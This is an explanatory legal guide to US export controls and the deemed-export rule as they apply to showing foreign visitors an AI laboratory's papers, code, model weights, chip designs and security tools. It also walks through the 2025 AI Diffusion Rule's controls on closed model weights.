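# Export control law and showing AI technology to foreign nationals

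## When does showing something to a foreign visitor count as an export?

Export controls are laws that restrict sending sensitive goods, software and know-how to other countries. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items.

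Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, called a deemed export. When an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visitor from Shanghai, the law treats the explanation as an export to China, even though both people stay in California and nothing leaves the building. A laboratory that invites foreign experts in can therefore run into export law just by explaining its work to them.

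### Where the rule comes from

The idea is older than the statute, and in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994), the Bureau of Export Administration, predecessor of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said it was only codifying a "long standing interpretation" that releasing technical data or source code to a foreign national was an export to that person's home country. BIS later explained in its *"Deemed Export" FAQs*, a page archived in 2012, that no method of passing on sensitive know-how works better than side-by-side work in a laboratory or on a production floor.

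Deemed exports accounted for about 846, or 7 percent, of the 12,446 export license applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed in fiscal year 2003, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The inspectors thought the controls were too weak, and in March 2005 BIS asked for comments on their recommendations. One recommendation was to judge people by country of birth instead of current citizenship, so a Canadian citizen born in Beijing would count as Chinese for these purposes. BIS received hundreds of comments, the Federation of American Scientists reported, and dropped the idea. It announced the withdrawal in *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006), and that Canadian citizen does not count as Chinese today.

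Most of the present wording dates from a 2016 rule in which BIS rewrote the EAR's main definitions. Two years later Congress wrote the core principle, previously based only on the agency's interpretation, into statute, though BIS can still adjust the details. The definition of "export" in the U.S. Code (2020) now includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Congress also added a policy of regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction".

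A laboratory can ask five questions to find out whether it needs a license to show something to a visitor. Is it subject to the EAR? Is it technology or source code? Has anyone released it to the visitor? Is the visitor a foreign person? Would an export to that person's country need a license? If any answer is no, the deemed-export rule normally doesn't require a license.

### Is it subject to the EAR?

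Almost everything in the United States is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) by default, as are US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made items. "Subject to the EAR" means only that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over the item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR with most of the rules that matter here, explicitly warns that an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license.

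BIS puts sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3E001, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99. EAR99 technology usually needs no license, though that can depend on who receives it.

Some information escapes the EAR altogether, and the two largest exclusions are for published information and fundamental research.

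Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. The owner can do this by posting it on an open website, distributing it without limit at a conference that the interested public can attend, or placing it in a library open to all. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that an author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organizers, if she intends the contents to become public on acceptance. A closed briefing for invited guests does not fit any of these descriptions, regardless of how many guests attend.

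Under this exclusion, a company can take its own unclassified technology out of the EAR by publishing it. That bothered some people who commented on the 2016 rule. One called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the posting brief. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) nonetheless confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. There are narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files ready to drive a machine tool that makes firearms, which stay controlled even when published.

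Section 734.8 places unpublished technology and software outside the EAR if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The concept dates from a 1985 presidential directive. The section includes software because thirty-two commenters objected to a 2015 draft that mentioned only technology. Some of them pointed out that researchers can write up a finding in computer language as well as in prose.

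Research can qualify for the exclusion whether it is done at a company or a university, as long as the scientists are free to publish it. It can still qualify if publication is briefly delayed to protect patent rights, or if a sponsor checks that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's own secrets. But once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result is subject to the EAR again.

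The exclusion covers the results of research, not the information used to produce them. If a firm lends a university a controlled proprietary method on condition of secrecy, the firm may need a license before a foreign student sees the method, even if the student's findings will appear in a journal. Similarly, a company that publishes a paper may be free to discuss it with anyone but still need a license to show a foreign visitor the unpublished tools behind it.

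### Is it technology or source code?

"Technology" here has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: the information someone needs to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current definitions include formulae, models, photographs, diagrams, spoken words and whatever a person learns by looking. Other information, such as a company's hiring plans, is not subject to the EAR.

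Software needs more care. Source code is a program as people write and read it, and object code is the form a machine runs after a compiler has translated it. Section 734.13 makes the release of source code to a foreign person in the United States a deemed export and expressly leaves out object code. A company in Boston may thus hand a foreign visitor a compiled program without making a deemed export, provided that the program gives away no controlled technology or source code. The exclusion stops at the border. If the visitor flies home with the program on a laptop, that is an ordinary export, because sending or taking an item out of the country "in any manner" counts as one. (Encryption code has its own definition of export, in section 734.17.)

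BIS explained in 2016 that the EAR also do not control services as such, apart from a few provisions. The main one restricts what US persons may do to help with weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and BIS has since extended it to some military-intelligence work. The limited control of services and the exclusion of object code both matter when a visitor only wants to use a running AI model. A June 2026 order forbade foreign nationals to use two models from Anthropic, an American AI company.

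### Has anyone released it?

Under section 734.15, a release happens either when a foreign person's inspection of an item, by eye or otherwise, reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person, in speech or in writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to the rules, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical occasions.

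The definition of "release" used to be broader. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), included visual inspection of US-origin equipment and facilities by foreign nationals, so, read literally, a walk through a factory was enough. BIS dropped the phrase in 2016, explaining that a person who sees a machine does not necessarily learn any technology from it, and that some of what is visible is not technology. It added that a brief look at an item is "not necessarily sufficient" to release the know-how behind it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because, by definition, it reveals nothing. Under that rule, a visitor who sits beside an unlocked terminal and never touches it has received no technology.

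Relying too heavily on this reassurance is risky for a laboratory, because BIS said only "not necessarily" and some information takes seconds to absorb. For example, an engineer can read an unpublished formula off a whiteboard while walking past. Commenters worried that the definition was not explicit enough that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology. BIS answered that the intent was clear and added nothing to the definition. The reassurance about brief looks is therefore in the explanation that BIS published with the rule, while the regulation has only the word "reveals". How much a glance reveals will depend on what the visitor sees and how much the visitor knows about the field. A specialist can learn more from thirty seconds in front of a piece of equipment than a minister on a courtesy call can.

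BIS calls passwords and decryption keys "access information". A person who uses a password to obtain controlled technology causes a release and needs whatever authorization an export would need, even if he did not know that the technology was controlled. Knowledge does matter for the person who gives him the password, who needs authorization if she knows that sharing it will lead to an unauthorized release. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from willful avoidance of the facts, so an employee who shares a login does not protect herself by deliberately not asking what it opens. Merely possessing an encrypted copy is not a release if the encryption meets the standard in section 734.18.

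### Is the visitor a foreign person, and of which country?

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee or a person with asylum. Tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats are foreign persons. So are foreign governments and their agencies, and companies that are not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States. Congress used the same definition in ECRA.

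The next step is to assign the foreign person to a country. Under section 734.13(b), a release in the United States is a deemed export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". In its 2012 answers, BIS treats an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom as British, including when he travels to Germany or the United States. If he then becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, BIS still treats him as British because his British citizenship is more recent.

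The rule is mechanical, so a Canadian who later takes up permanent residency in China would count as Chinese. It is also harder to apply than it looks, because not every country has an equivalent of the green card. Commenters raised this problem in 2016, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that the concern was valid but put off resolving it. On its *Deemed exports* page, BIS invites questions about uncertain cases, which it decides by looking at family, professional, financial and employment ties to see which country the person is more strongly connected to. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* still refers more loosely to a person's "country or countries of nationality", which might suggest that every passport counts, but the regulation is the binding text, and it refers to only one country.

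The ITAR have the opposite rule. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, a release of military technical data is an export to "all countries in which the foreign person has held or holds citizenship", and to any country of current permanent residency. Releasing such data to someone who gave up Chinese citizenship decades ago is therefore still an export to China. China is on the ITAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, and Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, a law firm's guide, describes a policy of denial for defense trade with every country on that list. Unlike the EAR, the ITAR also treat performing a "defense service" for a foreign person as an export. Laboratories therefore need to know which regulations cover a piece of information before they consider a visitor's citizenship. If the information falls exclusively under the ITAR, the EAR do not apply to it.

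### Would an export to that country need a license?

A deemed export needs a license only if an actual export of the same technology to the same country would. For most entries on the Commerce Control List, the exporter finds the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and checks whether the destination has a mark in the matching column of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Country Chart*. China has a mark in 13 of the 16 columns, while Croatia, a NATO member, has marks in five.

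Even where there is a mark, an export may qualify for a license exception instead of needing an individual license. A license exception is a standing permission to export under certain conditions, and its availability often depends on the destination's country group. Group A contains the countries with the lightest restrictions, and its subgroup A:5 consists of close military allies, including Canada. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updates it to match the State Department's list. The State Department removed Cambodia from its list in November 2025, and BIS removed it from D:5 the following February (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

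The same rule applies to US technology abroad. If staff at an American company's London office explain controlled US technology to a Chinese visitor, that is a deemed reexport to China under section 734.14. The EAR have exemptions for such offices, but they are of limited use for visits. One applies if the office itself may lawfully have the technology and knows that it could be sent without an individual license to the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The other two cover only permanent and regular employees, which in the simplest case means people employed for at least a year, so they don't cover a delegation visiting for a week. One of these lets an office share technology with employees from outside the A:5 group after screening them for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. BIS presumes that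 an employee with such contacts is a diversion risk, but nationality alone does not bar access.

### One tour, three visitors

Suppose three engineers visit an American laboratory. The first is a Chinese citizen on a visitor's visa. The second is a Chinese citizen with a US green card. The third was born a Chinese citizen in Shanghai and is now a Canadian citizen, with no later citizenship or residency elsewhere.

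| Visitor | Foreign person? | Destination under the EAR | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a visa | Yes | China | China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | No | None | None |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen | Yes | Canada | Canada and China |

The tour opens with a talk on a paper that the laboratory has already put online. All three may listen and ask questions, as long as the answers contain only public information. Next they pass a hall of servers behind glass and can see roughly how many machines there are. Under BIS's 2016 reasoning, this is probably not a release unless the layout or labels reveal controlled technology to a trained viewer.

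Then a staff engineer starts explaining the unpublished design of a chip that the laboratory is developing. Assume that, under its ECCN, the design technology needs a license for export to China but not to Canada. The engineer may explain the design to the green card holder, who is not a foreign person, and to the Canadian, whose deemed destination is Canada. She may not explain it to the visitor on the visa until the laboratory has a license. With all three in the room, no one may discuss the design aloud until then. If the design were military technical data under the ITAR, the Canadian would have to leave as well, because her former citizenship would make the conversation an export to China.

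A green card holder who carries the design to Beijing still makes an actual export, which may require a license. If the laboratory knows beforehand that she plans to do so without a required license, it breaks the law by giving her the design, since the EAR forbid anyone to release technology knowing that a violation is about to follow.

A visitor's employer can also affect whether a license is needed. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license that would not otherwise be required. In its 2012 answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that an Indian scientist's past employment at a listed Indian organization did not change the usual test. But a scientist on sabbatical from such an organization was still its employee, so a release to him was a release to the organization, and the sanctions then in force covered any technology subject to the EAR, including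 EAR99 technology. By the same reasoning, if the first visitor on the tour were on leave from a listed Chinese institute, the laboratory might need a license even for proprietary know-how that is not on the control list. Separate rules restrict exports to Chinese military and military-intelligence users.

It is less clear whether a green card would solve that problem. BIS's answer concerned a foreign national, and a permanent resident is not one. But a foreign ministry or institute is itself a foreign person, and a laboratory that briefs a green card holder visiting as that organization's delegate may be briefing the organization.

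## Which parts of an AI laboratory are controlled today?

As of December 2026, no entry on the US Commerce Control List names general-purpose AI models, their weights, or the methods of training them. The list does cover encryption, tools for breaking into computers, and the advanced chips and servers that models run on, so export law can be stricter about a laboratory's next chip than about its best model.

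The table shows how the rules usually apply to a Chinese citizen on a visitor's visa. It assumes that the visitor's employer is not on any US restricted-party list, that nobody has a weapons or military use in mind, and that Commerce has not sent the laboratory a letter imposing a special requirement.

| What the laboratory holds | Kind of item | Likely classification | License needed to share it? |
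|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers and open weights | Published material | Outside the EAR | No |
| Unpublished training code, methods and data | Source code or technology | Usually EAR99 | Usually no |
| Closed weights | Probably technology | Usually EAR99 since November 2026 | Usually no |
| AI chip and server designs | Technology | 3E001, 4E001 | Not under the AI-chip rules, but sometimes under others |
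| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | Technology | 3E905 | Yes |
| Encryption | Software or technology | 5D002, 5E002 | Know-how: yes, unless an exception applies. Code: special rules |
| Intrusion tools and know-how | Software or technology | 4D004, 4E001 | Yes for source code and know-how, unless an exception applies |

### Papers and open weights

The EAR's exclusion for published material covers software and technology as well as prose, so it exempts open weights along with papers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some closed weights on the control list but did not change this exclusion. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights in any way. A visitor from Beijing may download an open model, analyze it and discuss the findings with its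 developers.

Weights that a company gives only to approved researchers are not published, however many researchers it approves. A company that publishes its weights may still withhold the training data, the code that filtered the data, and its notes on failed training runs. An engineer who answers a visitor's question about any of these is disclosing unpublished technology, which is subject to the EAR even if the disclosure needs no license.

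### Training code, methods and data

Unpublished training code is source code, and an explanation of how to train a model is technology, so sharing either with a foreign visitor can be a deemed export. Whether it needs a license depends on its classification. Most technology entries on the control list cover information about a product that is also listed. Entry 3E001, for instance, covers technology for developing or producing certain electronics. A training method produces a model, and general-purpose models are not on the list, so the method is usually classified as EAR99.

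Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined the same difficulty at the international level in 2026. He started from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states from which the United States and its allies take much of their control lists. Under the arrangement, information is controlled technology only if it is "required" for a listed product to reach the performance or function that put it on the list. Software is controlled if an entry describes it, or if it is specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a listed product.

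Brockmann concludes that basic learning algorithms mostly fail the "required" test, even when the finished model is controlled, because they have many other uses. For example, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights after each error is the same for a missile seeker and a spam filter.

Training data is harder to classify. Raw data enables very little by itself, but as people select, label and restructure it, their choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. For example, a million photographs with every armored vehicle outlined are much stronger evidence of their owner's plans than a million random photographs. Brockmann suggests looking for such signs of purpose at each stage of development.

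Brockmann's approach suits arms manufacturers, which often build a proprietary data set for a single system. It works much less well for a frontier laboratory's general-purpose model, which a customer can buy off the shelf and use in a weapon. He accepts that controls can't cover every transfer of widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. He would rather governments add control-list entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, and publish guidance on how they interpret "required" and "specially designed".

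The United States tried a narrow entry of this kind in January 2020, when BIS listed certain software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial images. BIS used the 0Y521 series. The eCFR's *Regional stability* (section 742.6 of the EAR) reserves this series largely for emerging technologies not yet on the list. Commerce can add an item to the series if the Defense and State Departments agree. The entry expires after a year, and the item becomes EAR99, unless BIS extends the entry or moves the item to another one. BIS could list a particular training method in the same way if it thought the method gave a significant military or intelligence advantage.

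Some of a laboratory's code and know-how relates to a listed product. Software that engineers wrote specially to develop an advanced AI chip can fall under the software entry for that chip. A model that a laboratory adapts for a weapon could fall under a military entry or under the ITAR. The laboratory therefore has to classify its work piece by piece, but most of an AI researcher's daily work has no obvious entry. Similarly, none of the ECCNs named in the Bureau of Industry and Security's standard conditions for deemed-export licenses is specific to AI models or algorithms. They include 3E001 for electronics, 4E001 for computers and 5E001 for telecommunications.

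### Closed weights

The weights of the most advanced closed models had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, until November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry, and it formally rescinded that rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Two law firms' guides, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirm that the rescission removed the entry for weights.

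The E in 4E091 shows that BIS regarded weights as technology. Brockmann thinks that "technical data" could include a trained model. This classification matters inside the United States because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If weights are technology, a laboratory that gives a foreign visitor a copy makes a deemed export. If the weights are also EAR99, the laboratory usually needs no license, even when the visitor is Chinese.

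Under the control list alone, a company could therefore give a Chinese citizen in California a copy of an unreleased frontier model. A sensible company wouldn't, because the copy would be very valuable to a competitor and the end-use rules described below might well forbid sharing it. Commerce can also immediately require a license for one company's model by sending the company an is-informed letter, which is a private notice that it needs a license for a stated transaction. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter.

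Copying model weights matters far more than looking at them. A person who sees a screenful of weights learns almost nothing, so a glance is unlikely to be a release. Using a running model raises a separate question. BIS has long held that someone abroad who uses software on a US server receives no export if they get no code, license key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

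### Chips and servers

ECCN 3A090 covers the advanced processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. ECCNs 3E001 and 4E001 cover most of the technology for both. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November rule did not change the technical thresholds in these entries. Sending the controlled chips or their design files to China still requires a license.

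Explaining a chip design to a Chinese citizen in the United States is different, because the rules exempt deemed exports. Section 742.6(a)(6) sets the license requirements for advanced computing and chipmaking items. Under its paragraph (iv), the requirements "in paragraphs (a)(6)(i) through (iii) of this section" "do not apply to ...". Paragraph (i) has its own exemptions for chipmaking equipment and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor. This was the wording in June 2026. The November rule amended paragraph (iii), so a laboratory should check that (iv) has not changed before relying on it.

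Under that wording, the engineer in the tour described earlier could have explained the chip design to all three visitors without a license if (a)(6) had been the only control on it, but the exemption has limits.

It removes only the requirements in (a)(6). National-security controls also cover some technology in 3E001, and those still apply to a Chinese visitor. The controls in 3E002, which covers know-how for certain processor cores, also still apply. A laboratory that designs its own chips has to check every reason for control in the entry.

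A stricter rule applies to newer transistor technology. Entry 3E905 covers know-how for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. The most advanced manufacturing processes use these transistors. Section 742.6(a)(10) exempts many deemed exports of this technology, but not those to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5, both of which include China. A general license covers Chinese employees and contractors whom a company had hired by September 6, 2024, subject to reporting (Wilson Sonsini, 2024), but it does not cover visitors.

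The exemption in (a)(6) also applies only inside the United States, so the full requirements apply if the visitor takes a chip design file home to Shanghai. Paragraph (iv) doesn't distinguish between employees and visiting delegations, but an employee may live in California for years before this question comes up, while a delegation will soon go home. A laboratory that gives detailed design documents to someone visiting for a week will therefore find it hard to argue that it didn't know where the documents were going.

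Knowledge of how to run the machines is less sensitive than knowledge of how to build them. Entry 3E001 covers the development and production of chips, not their use. Some computer entries cover "use", but BIS confirmed in 2006 that information counts as "use" only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. An engineer who explains to a visitor how she divides a training run among ten thousand processors has described operation and probably little else.

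Seeing a server hall in the United States also doesn't break the new rules on remote computing, because a visitor who walks past the processors doesn't cause anyone to export them. The November 2026 rule added section 744.24, which requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the threshold is equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H100 processors, and the rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. The rule also covers software and technology for the chips, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that part too as a control on exports to foreign countries.

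### Encryption and intrusion tools

AI laboratories use encryption to protect weights and customer data, among other things. Most of it comes from public software libraries, and much of that software is outside the EAR. A laboratory's own encryption software may fall under ECCN 5D002, and the know-how behind it under 5E002. National-security controls on both apply to China, although a license exception for encryption covers many ordinary commercial cases. The exception is narrower when the recipient is a foreign government.

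Section 734.17 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) has a separate definition of export for encryption code, including both source code and object code. It mainly covers sending code abroad or putting it where people abroad can download it, but it also covers transfers inside the United States to "an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country". Even compiled encryption software could therefore be a problem if the visitors come from a foreign ministry, whereas other compiled programs normally are not. The simplest course is to keep unpublished encryption code out of the tour, since visitors rarely need to see it.

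Laboratories encounter controls on intrusion tools more often now that they test whether their models can break into computers. ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software", which means programs that evade a computer's defenses to take data or change how the machine runs. ECCN 4E001 covers know-how for developing intrusion software, but excludes information shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Both need a license for China unless an exception applies, and the exception for cybersecurity items has extra limits for governments.

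A general-purpose model that happens to be good at finding security holes is probably not "specially designed" for intrusion. A program that a laboratory builds around the model to write attacks, deliver them and control the compromised machines comes much closer to fitting the control entry. A security team that wants to show foreign colleagues how it tests a model can describe the test in general terms and demonstrate the result, but it should determine the export classification of the attack tools before showing their source code.

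### Who the visitor works for, and what the know-how is for

An EAR99 classification determines only what the control list requires. Part 744 of the EAR adds requirements based on who the recipient is or what they will do with an item. These requirements also apply to deemed exports. In a training presentation archived in 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies to screen the parties and check for prohibited end uses before releasing technology to a foreign national.

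Four sections matter most to an AI laboratory:

- **744.6** contains the limits, described earlier, on US persons' help with certain weapons and military-intelligence work. It can apply even when the person shares nothing that is subject to the EAR, so published material gives no complete protection.
- **744.21** covers military uses and users. For China it reaches only a specified set of items, and EAR99 know-how is normally not among them.
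- **744.22** covers military-intelligence uses and users, and it reaches everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology.
- **744.23** covers supercomputers, advanced chips and chipmaking.

Of these, section 744.22 is the most likely to cover a conversation about training methods. The laboratory needs a license if it knows, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, that the know-how is going to a Chinese military-intelligence body. A visitor from such a body is unlikely to disclose the affiliation. According to the National Law Review, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on the military-intelligence controls, even though the company was selling its models to the general public. If that report is right, Commerce reads the section broadly enough to apply it to an AI product with no particular military customer.

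BIS has also linked AI training to these end uses in general terms. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes a May 2025 policy statement on the subject. In it, BIS treats supplying advanced chips or computing services to a cloud provider as a warning sign if the provider will train AI models for companies headquartered in China, because the models could serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covers computing power, not seminars, and it would be a stretch to say that it makes every Chinese AI researcher a warning sign. But a laboratory that explains its best unpublished training methods to a Chinese developer should expect officials to ask what the developer will train with them.

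The Entity List is simpler to apply because it consists of names. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds an organization when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. For many Chinese entries, the license requirement covers all items subject to the EAR. Sharing an unpublished training technique with a Chinese researcher may therefore require a license if he works for a listed organization, even when sharing it with another Chinese researcher would not.

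An AI laboratory might well want to invite several of the listed organizations. BIS added the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2019. In January 2025 it added Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM family of open-weight models. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a prominent research institute. CyberScoop reported that the same round included Nettrix, Suma Technology and two other firms over their alleged work on Chinese supercomputers. BIS changes the list often, so a laboratory needs to check it again shortly before each visit.

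The clearest guidance on employees is still BIS's 2012 answer about the scientist on sabbatical, whom it treated as a representative of his listed employer. By that reasoning, a researcher from the Beijing Academy who comes to California for a week is subject to the academy's license requirement. The deemed-export exemption for AI chips wouldn't help him, because it removes only the requirements in 742.6(a)(6). The Wilson Sonsini flowchart likewise covers only people who are on no restricted-party list and subject to no other part 744 restriction.

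A BIS rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries that listed organizations own by half or more, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. That date has passed, so a laboratory has to check whether BIS has extended the suspension. If the rule is in force, these subsidiaries are under the same restrictions as their parents. If the rule is suspended, ownership alone does not bring a separately incorporated subsidiary under its parent's listing, but the laboratory still has to consider whether the parent will eventually get the know-how.

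The chip rules treat subsidiaries differently. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its license requirement for advanced computing items covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports. Suppose a Singaporean engineer works for the Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company. If the laboratory explains a training method to her, it goes by her citizenship and treats her as Singaporean. If her employer asks to buy the processors she saw on the tour, the seller has to go by the location of the parent company's headquarters, which is China.

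## What did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule do to closed model weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most heavily trained closed models on the US control list and required a license to send them anywhere. The Biden administration issued it in its last week in office, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule dealt with chips, which it rationed by sorting countries into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, it also contained the first export controls on model weights. BIS never enforced the rule, but it was US law for 22 months, and a future control on weights would probably borrow from its text.

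### Which weights the entry covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Parameters meant every value a model learns in training, including its weights. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Developers had to count the operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

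In a technical note, BIS explained how to count the operations used in training. In a simple network with N parameters, each training example takes 2N operations to pass forward through the network and another 4N to work out how to correct the parameters. Training on D examples therefore takes 6ND operations. The same formula is a common rule of thumb for language models, where each example is a token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

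BIS wrote a rule for developers who might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large model's output. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that other model.

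Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses it to generate a large amount of text. The company then trains a second model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on that text. Each training run is below the threshold, but the second model is treated as having used at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations and falls under the entry.

### Which models it left out

Published weights stayed outside the EAR. BIS also meant not to control any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because it reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download.

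The regulation measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. A closed model was exempt if it had taken fewer operations than would be needed, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. For instance, if matching the open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no license. A company could classify its own model with the help of official guidance, or ask BIS to do it.

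This test could exempt a closed model that was better than every open model, or control one that was no better. A company with secret and very efficient methods might beat every open model with only 2 × 10^26 operations, and its model would still be exempt. Or an open developer might match a leading closed model with just 5 × 10^25 operations and publish the method. Matching the open model would then take no more than 5 × 10^25 operations, so the exemption would not cover a closed model above the 10^26 threshold, even though anyone could download an equally capable model. BIS provided that the number would not fall as methods improved, which protected models that were already exempt but would not have helped in the second case.

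Fine-tuned open models needed their own provision. A company that downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result private has created unpublished weights. BIS left such a model uncontrolled as long as the extra training stayed within the higher of two limits:

- 2.5 × 10^25 operations
- 25 percent of the number of operations needed to match the best open model

Suppose the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number. A quarter of that is 5 × 10^25, which is higher than the fixed limit, so it becomes the allowance. A medical software company that trains the model further with 4 × 10^25 operations needs no license to export the resulting weights. If the company instead uses 6 × 10^25, it exceeds the allowance, and the model's total of 2.6 × 10^26 is above both the threshold and the number needed to match the best open model,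 so 4E091 applies.

BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the control-list entry sets it at 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. Some law-firm summaries give the percentage as 10 instead of 25, but the entry uses 10 percent only for data that another model generated.

### Where the weights could go

The license requirement applied to every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. A new license exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places receive controlled weights without an individual license anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The companies had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. The 18 places were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand,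 Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

If an export to one of the 18 did not qualify for the exception, the exporter could apply for a license. BIS said in its introduction to the rule that it would presume approval, but the only presumption in the regulation itself was of denial, for recipients headquartered anywhere else. Those recipients included companies from Poland, Israel, India and Singapore as well as China and Russia.

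Whether a company could use the exception depended on where it or its ultimate parent was headquartered. An Indian company's subsidiary in London faced a presumption of denial, while a British company's office in Bangalore could use the exception. If an American cloud provider trained a covered model for the US subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, BIS required the provider to treat the job as a warning sign that the weights might go to the parent without a license.

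The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, an item made in another country is subject to the EAR because of the US technology or equipment used to make it. For weights, BIS treated a foreign data center as a plant and its servers and processors as major components of that plant. If those components were advanced computing items subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights they produced were also subject to the EAR.

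BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. A French company that trained a closed model on Nvidia processors in Paris would therefore have needed a US license to send the weights to a bank in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The same would have applied if the company had first fine-tuned or compressed the weights on other hardware.

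### Foreign employees and visiting evaluators

Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. Giving them controlled weights was a deemed export, so without an exemption, each company would have needed licenses to let them work with its own models.

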